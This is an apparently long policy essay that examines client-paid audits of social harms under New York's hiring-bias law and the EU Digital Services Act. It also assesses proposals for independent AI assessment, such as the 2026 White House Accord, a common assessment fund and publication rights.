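Published AI evaluations contain little about harms that never end in a single disaster and that either spread over many people or fall on people outside the company's market. Carbon emissions and the treatment of data workers are the clearest examples, because developers could report both today. AI research also speeds up gradually, but people worry about this because it might lead to a catastrophe, and an evaluator can study it inside one company.

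The evidence is weaker for dependence, loss of skills and job losses, which are at the centre of the dispute. The social impact study covered only properties of a model that its developer can usually assess before anyone uses it. It deliberately left out effects on trust, inequality and employment, so its low scores don't apply to them. The remaining evidence is the older review by Google DeepMind researchers, which found very few evaluations of socioeconomic harm or damage to people's autonomy.

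## What happened when law required client-paid audits of social harms

A law can make companies examine social harms that they won't examine voluntarily. New York City did this for biased hiring, and the European Union did it for the effects of online platforms on elections, mental health and other areas. Under both laws the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so we can use them to test whether requiring an audit to cover a harm is enough to get that harm reported.

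Both laws require companies to publish audit results, and researchers have read most of what they published. But nobody other than the audited companies paid for a comparable set of audits, so the evidence can't isolate the effect of client payment. The auditors were also checking whether companies met legal duties, which differs from red teaming.

### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

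The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor also calculates ratios for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

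Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 50 candidates, and 35 of them are men, then 7% of the men and 3% of the women get interviews. The impact ratio for interviews is about 0.43, but the auditor would still report 1.0.

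The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the tool's success. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a stake, since the law requires employers to hire the auditor. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who disagreed about what else the rule allowed. Some auditors also sold clients advice on reducing bias, while others thought anyone who gave advice shouldn't be called an auditor. Some early audits came from another department of the employer, on the grounds that it was independent enough.

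### Few published audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, roughly meaning that the tool's output must outweigh every other factor or overrule a person. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test, and two employers with identical software could reach different answers. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up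 survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Although the city council required audits for hiring bias, an employer could therefore still take its own tool out of scope. Groves and colleagues found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was writing the rules, so some of the companies with the most to lose influenced the scope before any auditor was hired.

Employers could also pay for an audit and not publish it, and several auditors said that clients with a covered tool had done so. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a federal case could cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise the client to risk the fine.

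This fits poorly with the simplest form of the payment view, which predicts that clients will look harder for a harm once it can cost them money. Some of these employers did look, but their legal exposure then gave them a reason to hide the result. An auditor paid by the city would have dealt with the same employers and lawyers, though the city could have published the result itself.

The early published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the interviews said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have had an innocent reason, such as no longer using the tool in New York.

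Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This looks worse than the earlier figure partly because it counts whole audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios, rather than individual ratios. Still, the larger collection suggests that employers did not hide every bad result. Dozens of unflattering audits are now public, and probably few of them would be without the law.

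### What the ratio leaves out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, the applicants without it far outnumbered those with it.

The effect can be large even when data are missing for only a few people. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and there are 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.0. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups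 as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule has a sound statistical reason, since a ratio based on four people means very little. But it mostly removes Indigenous applicants, so an audit can omit a group that the law names.

The client and auditor also have discretion over which data to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let them exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do so. If an employer has too little historical data, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.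 Such an audit can apply the formula correctly without showing anything about how the tool treats applicants.

None of this proves that auditors slanted their work to please clients. They often couldn't get the data they wanted, because the law places duties on the employer, while the vendor that built the tool holds much of the information. Some clients insisted that a bad first result must have come from the wrong data. But one interviewee said openly that a candidate's needs were very different from an enterprise's, and that the firm had no duty to satisfy both at once.

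The law did have effects beyond the reports. Some auditors said it had prompted clients to keep better records and talk about how they used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York. That may have reduced algorithmic bias there, though nobody knows whether the human recruiters were fairer.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know a tool was involved, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to police this harm.

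The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. According to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department had received two complaints in two years. It had also found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

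The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

New York's mandate was weakly enforced, so the results can't show how client-paid audits would have worked under stronger enforcement. Employers might have published far more if they had expected somebody to check.

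### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a much wider range of harms. Under Article 34, the largest platforms and search engines must assess their "systemic risks" every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take measures to reduce these risks, and Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance.

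The independence rules in Article 37 are stricter than New York's. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. It needs proven expertise in managing risk, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data.

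These rules include several safeguards that defenders of paid assessment recommend, but they let the client choose the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports that many of the chosen firms already had relationships with the platforms.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sets out. Any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations. The platform must then publish a response and either carry out the recommendations or justify its refusal.

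Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI was also among the most frequent auditors in New York.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 in all 19 audits. Only X received any negative opinions. Auditors declined to give an opinion on some duties under these articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The rest received mostly positive opinions, some with comments.

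### Auditing a procedure and auditing a harm

In most cases, an auditor who gave a positive opinion on Article 34 had checked how the platform wrote its risk assessment. Readers could mistake such an opinion for an outside check of how much harm the platform does.

Suppose a video platform rates the risk that its recommendations damage teenagers' mental health as "low". An auditor checking the procedure would confirm that the platform had considered the risk, used a written scoring scale, recorded its reasons and linked the risk to some safeguard. The platform could pass that audit even if the rating was wrong. An auditor checking the harm would have to find out whether the risk really was low. The auditor might set up accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and count the videos about self-harm that the platform recommends, or use the platform's own records to study what happened to teenagers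 who watched them.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors had mostly examined procedure. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for each score, but the report doesn't indicate that EY questioned the criteria or estimated any risk itself. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the platform's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Yet many of these harms would come about through the recommendation algorithm.

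Even the recommendations tended to concern paperwork. Platforms must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised clearer policies on when this assessment is required, according to Albert. They didn't identify any feature that should have had one.

Part of the explanation is that the methods came from financial auditing. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, studied the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors had followed a general assurance standard, using techniques such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching someone carry out a process. These techniques work well for a payments system, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommendation system keeps changing and behaves differently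 for every user.

Documents from a platform can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read only TikTok's description of its explanations could have missed this.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use simulated accounts, which would make the audits more like red teaming. Simulated accounts would help auditors find harms that appear on the screen, but they would not show whether teenagers became more depressed over several years, for the same reasons that a two-week test can't show whether a chatbot makes people lonely.

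### The auditors' defence

Auditors have a reasonable excuse, because nobody had agreed on what a good assessment of these risks looked like. Accountants can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but no comparable rule defines how much effect on an election is too much. Solarova and colleagues confirm that the law sets no specific threshold for evidence, and that the EU's detailed audit rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) still described methods for assessing systemic risks under these articles as missing.

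The audit rules also require platforms to send their auditors the benchmarks they use. An auditor could read this as permission to judge a platform by its own definitions. EY's contract with Meta went further and ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". In its report on Facebook, EY therefore quoted the law, added Meta's definition where there was one, and checked Facebook against that.

Holznagel rejects this defence. The law requires auditors to assess compliance, which they can't do without deciding what the law means. Holznagel thinks regulators and the public can learn from seeing auditors interpret it differently. FTI had no better benchmarks than anyone else, but it applied published readability tests to decide whether X's terms of service were in plain language.

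The defence is strongest for the broadest harms, because no auditor could have proved in a few months that a platform had damaged democracy, and a firm that guessed might have faced a lawsuit. It is much weaker for requirements that anyone could check. For example, platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that the one on Facebook and Instagram didn't stay switched on. EY didn't report this as a problem, although a tester could have checked it on a phone.

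Another reason auditors gave for offering no opinion on the four platforms was that the European Commission was already investigating them and might hold important evidence the auditors hadn't seen. An industry group that includes the large accounting firms had recommended this approach, and EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook on these grounds. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the law. The result is perverse, because the auditors stopped work on the duties that most worried regulators. They probably did this more because they feared the Commission would contradict them than because they wanted to please the client, although the client benefits either way.

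Later audits suggest that auditors will fail a client when a duty is concrete enough. KPMG, which sells these audits, reports that in 2024/25 the most negative opinions concerned content moderation, such as how platforms handle users' complaints. The Commission's requests for information, however, had focused on systemic risks. This fits the view that diffuse harms go unreported because they are hard to test.

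### X changes its auditor

FTI's audit of X is the best evidence that a client-paid auditor can be critical. FTI gave its opinions even though the Commission was also investigating X. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but couldn't produce it. X also treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach purely as a safeguard. FTI thought X should have considered whether the policy created risks too.

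Most of these were still procedural failures. FTI showed that X hadn't done the work, but it didn't show that X had harmed anyone. X may also simply have been less compliant than the other audited companies.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. Following the group's advice, BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

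Albert describes this as X replacing an inconvenient auditor with one it could expect to be quieter. The sequence looks bad and is what the payment view predicts, but it is one case, and changing auditors is legal and sometimes healthy. AliExpress also changed its auditor, after a first audit with no negative opinions on these duties. The other 17 companies kept theirs. Satisfied clients, lenient auditors and the cost of starting again with a new firm could explain that equally well.

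X's motive may matter less than the lesson for other auditors. A firm deciding how hard to press a platform now knows that the harshest auditor of the first round lost its client within a year. The independence rules in Article 37 did not prevent this, because they restrict the auditor's fee and other business but let the platform hire someone else.

### How far the mandates worked

| | New York City | European Union |
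|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Bias by race and sex in hiring and promotion | A long list, including harm to elections and mental health |
| Who decides which companies are covered | In practice, each employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor produces | Impact ratios | An opinion on each legal duty |
| Whether a client can fail | No, there is no minimum ratio | Yes |
| First results | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit | All 19 companies published one |

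The clearest difference is in how many of the expected reports were published. The Commission named the companies that had to comply, so none of them could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and everyone knew how many reports to expect. New York's employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, and most of the expected reports never appeared. Clients paid for the audits in both places, so payment can't explain the difference.

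Hiring bias is also a useful test of the measurement explanation, because the auditor needs only a formula and some data. New York still produced few informative reports, and several clients withheld results they already had, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main obstacle. Auditors do seem to have applied the official formula inconsistently. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which should be impossible if every auditor compares each group with the most successful one.

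In Europe, the law required every large platform to consider harms such as election interference, and auditors could not drop them from the contract. But naming these harms did not lead anyone to measure them. CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management under the DSA* describes the published documents as short on detail and hard to compare, and Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* says they largely neglected how platform design contributes to harm.

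Audits covered slow harms worst. The law covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, but according to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), the first overview of systemic risks by the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, included only risks that had already materialised. No client paid for that overview. If regulators also wait for a harm to appear before they describe it, an auditor who left out a harm that might take ten years to develop would be doing the same as the regulators.

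## Whether different rules on payment, scope and publication would help

New York and the EU both let companies choose their own auditors, and neither approach produced much measurement of social harm. Reformers want to change more than who chooses the auditor. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from CDT, the civil society organisation where Bogen works, describes American proposals that range from audits of particular uses of AI to a government body that approves systems before release. Other proposals deal with who pays the assessor, who writes the scope and who may publish.

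Nobody has tested these rules in AI the way Duflo and colleagues tested payment in Gujarat, so most of the arguments for them are about incentives. One set of rules is about to be tried in practice, because six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers in the voluntary, two-page accord: the company sets up controls, an internal team checks that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

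The controls are supposed to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. The named risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that break into other computer systems. All of these would badly harm the developer as well as the public.

The auditor's job is to assess whether the controls are working. Suppose a developer has a good system for detecting people who want to make a weapon but none for detecting users who are becoming dependent on its chatbot. The auditor could test the first system, find that it works and write a favourable report without anyone breaching the accord. Europe's platform auditors had a similar problem when they checked a company's procedure rather than the harm.

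The accord improves one step by having the outside auditor report to the board committee, which the red team in the Japanese procedure does not do. A product manager would therefore find it harder to get a finding toned down. This helps less if the directors would also prefer a mild report, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to settle the standards. Auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired in December might also help write the standards in January and then review its own advice in the spring.

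Desai warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design, which the accord doesn't prohibit. The accord also doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence, or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. Desai thinks two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, partly because they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

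Both critics do this kind of work for a living, and strict entry requirements would keep out some of their competitors. That is a good reason to be wary of the remedies, such as accreditation, but a weaker reason to doubt the complaint, which anyone can check against a two-page document.

The definitions Desai wants would mostly help with softening. Wheeler (2026) notes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even a completely independent auditor would be checking the controls the company chose to have. The accord also has no penalty for a company that ignores it, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

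### Paying assessors from a common fund

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers instead pay into an AI Assessment Fund, run by an independent non-profit that would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would stop assessing a company after a set period. They could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

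Koivula and Tlaie suggest that companies contribute 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. That would be $9.5 million for a company investing $19 billion and $50 million for one investing $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a deeper audit might cost $1 million or more, so even the smaller contribution could pay for several.

The fund would change who chooses and pays the assessor, which should reduce softening. A developer that disliked a report couldn't drop the firm that wrote it, but it could still threaten to leave the fund. If five companies contributed $10 million, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $50 million, the largest would supply about 42% of the budget, and the fund's director would be in much the same position as an auditor with one big client. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but Koivula and Tlaie describe a scheme that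 companies set up themselves.

Under one proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money for a fund. The forum considers outside assessment especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or a developer introduces new kinds of safeguards. A fund that started with the forum's money would probably also adopt its priorities at first.

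The historical model for the plan is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They had a strong reason to pay, because an explosion could destroy their own businesses as well as kill people. TÜV is therefore a less encouraging precedent for harms that leave the owner's business intact.

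The plan is vague on scope. The fund would approve evaluation methods after consulting industry, academics and non-profits, but Koivula and Tlaie don't propose a list of harms or say who would write one. Whoever drafted the fund's contracts could leave a harm out, as clients can now, but would have less reason to protect any one company.

Random assignment goes further than the fund because nobody chooses which firm gets the job. If a lottery decides who assesses the developer next year, a lenient report doesn't improve the firm's chances, so the firm gains almost nothing by pleasing the developer. By DeAngelo's reasoning, even a small firm with little to lose elsewhere would then do better to be honest, provided it couldn't sell the developer other services.

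A lottery would need enough qualified firms in each specialty, because someone who specialises in biological weapons can't stand in for someone who breaks into computer networks. If a specialty has only two qualified firms and one already advises the developer, only one is left to choose. Random assignment also affects only the choice of assessor, so the selected firm would receive the same scope as any other.

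### Standards for independence

Another approach leaves the client paying but sets conditions for the work. AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, covers access, resources, autonomy and openness about methods. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need to be able to ask the model any question under this standard, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and the freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

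Giving evaluators control over how results appear would make it harder to soften findings, and giving them control over scope directly addresses the problem of risks being left out. These rules go further than a flat fee or a promise of non-interference. But a standard can only apply to evaluations that take place. AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has access, as Adan and colleagues point out, and a developer that wanted no surprises could give access to a firm that has never shown any interest in dependence or jobs. Even with full autonomy, that firm would test for cyberattacks instead.

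Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by government AI institutes. Projects in which the evaluators designed the work but somebody else controlled the computers, data, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. In one joint exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing.

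This result partly follows from the definitions, because an evaluator counts as fully independent only if it can keep working without its suppliers' approval. The sample is also small. But the distinction between choosing a question and being able to answer it is useful here. A firm that is free to study whether a chatbot makes people lonelier can do little with that freedom if it has only two weeks and no access to the usage logs.

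Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1, the lowest, matches the best current practice, and the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At that level, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, but at level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

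The levels would make it harder to pass off a light check as a thorough one. They would also discourage some softening, since an auditor who has seen the underlying records can tell when a company's account leaves something out. Higher levels include more risks, but only within the categories the proposal covers, so a level 4 audit could provide near certainty about cybersecurity without addressing the loss of skills.

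Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. If a chatbot gains long-term memory in March, an assessment from January may no longer apply. Regular reassessment could help with slow harms if later audits looked at what had happened to users in the meantime. Audits that only repeated the original attacks would keep missing the same things.

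### A list that the client can't shorten

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with scope more directly. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

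Manipulation is the only one of the four that resembles the diffuse harms in this dispute. It means strategically distorting what large populations, or people with important decisions to make, believe or do. That includes damage to public debate, but it is a poor fit for the damage that could follow if millions of people asked the same few chatbots what to think, with nobody trying to manipulate them.

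Addressing other societal risks is optional in practice. The code requires developers to consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and its examples include public mental health, discrimination, the environment and economic security. But each developer decides whether any of these is a "systemic" risk of its own model, and if it decides that none is, it doesn't have to do anything more about them.

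The code lists characteristics that should inform this decision. One is how fast a harm could happen, which counts against including harms that build up over ten years. Another is whether the harm would be hard to reverse, which could count in favour of including a lasting loss of skill. A developer could therefore defend either including or excluding such a loss.

Still, this is better than an ordinary contract in one respect. A company has to tell the EU's AI Office how it identified its risks, so the office can question why it left out dependence. In a private red team exercise, the subject may never come up. But this helps only if the office asks, and the first round of platform audits showed how easily companies can discuss a harm without measuring it.

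The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible for a new field, but it is likely to matter most for the harms that have the fewest specialists. The code gives little detail on how much access the evaluators should get.

### Publishing what assessors find

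An unconditional right to publish would stop developers from using their review of outside assessments to soften the findings. A developer could still correct mistakes by publishing a reply.

Clients can anticipate mandatory publication and try to avoid it. If the New York employers who kept their bias audits private had known that the auditor would publish regardless, some might not have ordered an audit. A client that can't soften a finding also has more reason to exclude that risk from the test.

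In the earlier made-up case, ten of 100 assessments test for dependence, eight detect it and clients soften half of those findings, which leaves four clear warnings. Suppose a right to publish ends all the softening, but some of the ten clients respond by dropping dependence from the scope. If three drop it, the remaining seven tests produce between five and six clear warnings, a small improvement. If six drop it, the remaining four produce about three, and the public learns less than before. Publication rights therefore work best when the client doesn't control the scope.

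Some secrecy is reasonable. In an essay summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart argues for as much openness as possible with "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as test data on chemical weapons or working jailbreaks. A company can't cite security to suppress findings about slow harms, such as evidence that a chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier, because a terrorist couldn't use them.

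People without a contract could also report problems. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a version for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure, that the researcher Ghosh presented at a workshop. This version includes automated verification of reports and a process for adjudicating disputes.

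Adjudication could be valuable because developers and outsiders disagree about what counts as a flaw. An adjudicator could rule that giving worse answers to people who write in dialect is a flaw, even if the company has no policy on dialects. Findings are less likely to be softened when an adjudicator rates them, and the outsider also chooses what to look for without asking the company.

A flaw report usually needs to describe something others can reproduce, which a complaint like "This chatbot has made me worse at writing" does not. A developer could reasonably reject one such complaint, and perhaps a hundred. Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects that no single doctor could prove, because a pattern may emerge later. A disclosure scheme for AI could do the same, but somebody would have to be responsible for looking for patterns.

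Adan and colleagues note that outside researchers who probe AI models can lose their access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour. A company that offered one would promise not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith, and ideally not to close their accounts either. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors and for researchers acting in good faith. A safe harbour costs companies little and would help journalists and academics who study subjects no client would pay for, but it wouldn't give them the private data that most studies of slow harms require.

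### Letting the public do the testing

Public red teaming opens the work to people with no professional connection to AI. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked chatbots that eight companies had provided. The White House supported the organisers.

The case for these events is that a few dozen specialists can't anticipate what thousands of people with different languages, jobs and backgrounds would notice. This is plausible, particularly for offensive stereotypes or bad advice that only a local person would recognise. It is hard to say how much of what the public finds is new to the companies, because the records of what their own testers had already found are private.

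Sponsors can influence a contest much as clients influence a contract, because someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack and which attacks earn prizes. Developers helped pay for Gray Swan's autumn contest, for example. The organisers can resist such pressure more easily than a private tester can, because hundreds of participants know what they were asked to do. But the organisers may depend on the sponsors for next year's prize money and access to unreleased models.

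Public contests can widen the range of people who choose the attacks, but they do little to address harms that take months. Contestants at DEF CON had 50 minutes each, which is enough time to get a chatbot to insult someone or invent a fact.

### Cost, access and a shortage of assessors

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, as the contributions to the proposed fund show, but a more serious one for everyone else. A company that has budgeted for 100 hours of testing on its customer-service chatbot can't pay for a lead auditor, rotating assessors and a long-term study. Desai, who would like requirements to match the risk, points out that assessments smaller firms can't afford would leave gaps across the market.

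Losing access is a greater worry for assessors who want more independence. Bogen describes a trade-off in which each kind of assessment gives up some access for credibility, or some credibility for access. A developer that has to let assessors set the scope and publish anything may prefer not to invite any. Developers can make that choice only while inviting outsiders is voluntary, so the risk of losing access is more an argument for legal requirements than for gentler assessors.

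Some assessors would also cope better than others if developers cut them off. In the comments on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood writes that this would be unfortunate but wouldn't threaten the organisation's existence. Redwood can risk annoying developers because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with them. Being cut off would threaten the survival of a commercial tester that gets most of its income from those developers.

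The shortage of specialists is probably the most immediate obstacle, and six companies are due to hire auditors by New Year's Eve. Ahmad, who wrote about OpenAI's outside testing, told the Stanford workshop that there was no clear way to tell which evaluators were trustworthy in which areas. If the six companies all turn to the large accounting firms for this reason, the audits may resemble the procedural ones those firms produced in Europe.

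interface, a European think tank, wants the EU's AI Office and national governments to build up the supply of assessors with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing institutes. That could help with diffuse harms as well, if some of the grants went to people who study them. A market that grows to meet developers' present demand will mostly train more specialists in cybersecurity and biology.

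### What governments and foundations pay for

Anyone who pays for assessments instead of the client will have their own priorities. Governments care about society, but they treat some risks to it as more urgent than others. Newsday (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 under which the federal government can vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily.

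The payer here has no stake in any developer's profits, yet the scope again covers dramatic dangers and leaves out gradual ones. A month would also be too short for even a five-week experiment like the one by Zhao and colleagues. Public funding doesn't guarantee publication either, so the public can't examine the arrangement very closely. In September, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote to the president asking the government to publish the framework, which it had kept confidential.

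Political priorities also change. Ten members, including the United States, Kenya and the EU, set up a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), and has "re-focused" on the science of evaluation to support confident adoption of AI. This may not be bad for diffuse harms, which need better measurement. But a network that aims to support adoption has a mild reason to avoid asking whether adoption makes people lonelier or less skilled.

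Government evaluators also run short of time and staff. The UK AI Security Institute summarises advice from France's institute that evaluators with limited resources should prioritise tests by first working out how relevant the results will be to a decision. This is good advice for most purposes, but when the decision is whether to release a model next month, a two-year study of its users' writing can't affect the outcome and will always rank last.

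Foundations can be more patient, though the next grant still depends on them. In their analysis of African projects, Adan and colleagues counted a philanthropic grant as giving evaluators control of their resources while it lasts, and free credits from an AI company as giving only partial control. Many donors who pay for AI evaluation worry mainly about catastrophes, so an evaluator who wants to please them has good reason to study deception or biological weapons. Koivula and Tlaie also find philanthropic money too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

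A foundation has less reason than a developer to want a finding toned down, because it has no product launch to protect. But the different payers look surprisingly alike in their choice of subject.

### Who would look for the slow harms

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The proposals vary considerably in how they address this, and most do more to prevent findings from being softened than to prevent risks from being excluded from the scope of testing.

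| Proposal | Step it changes | Softening | Scoping out | Who must look for slow, diffuse harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Hiring an auditor and reporting to the board | Helps somewhat | Little effect | Nobody |
| Assessment Fund | Choosing and paying the assessor | Helps | Helps only if the fund sets the scope | Nobody yet |
| Random assignment | Choosing the assessor | Helps | No effect | Nobody |
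| AEF-1 | Access, methods and reporting | Helps | Helps if the assessor is interested | Nobody |
| Assurance levels | Checking the company's claims | Helps | Helps within the listed risks | The auditor, for addiction and dependence |
| EU code | Scope | Little effect | Helps for four risks | The developer, which may decide they don't count |
| Right to publish | Publication | Helps | Could make it worse | Nobody |
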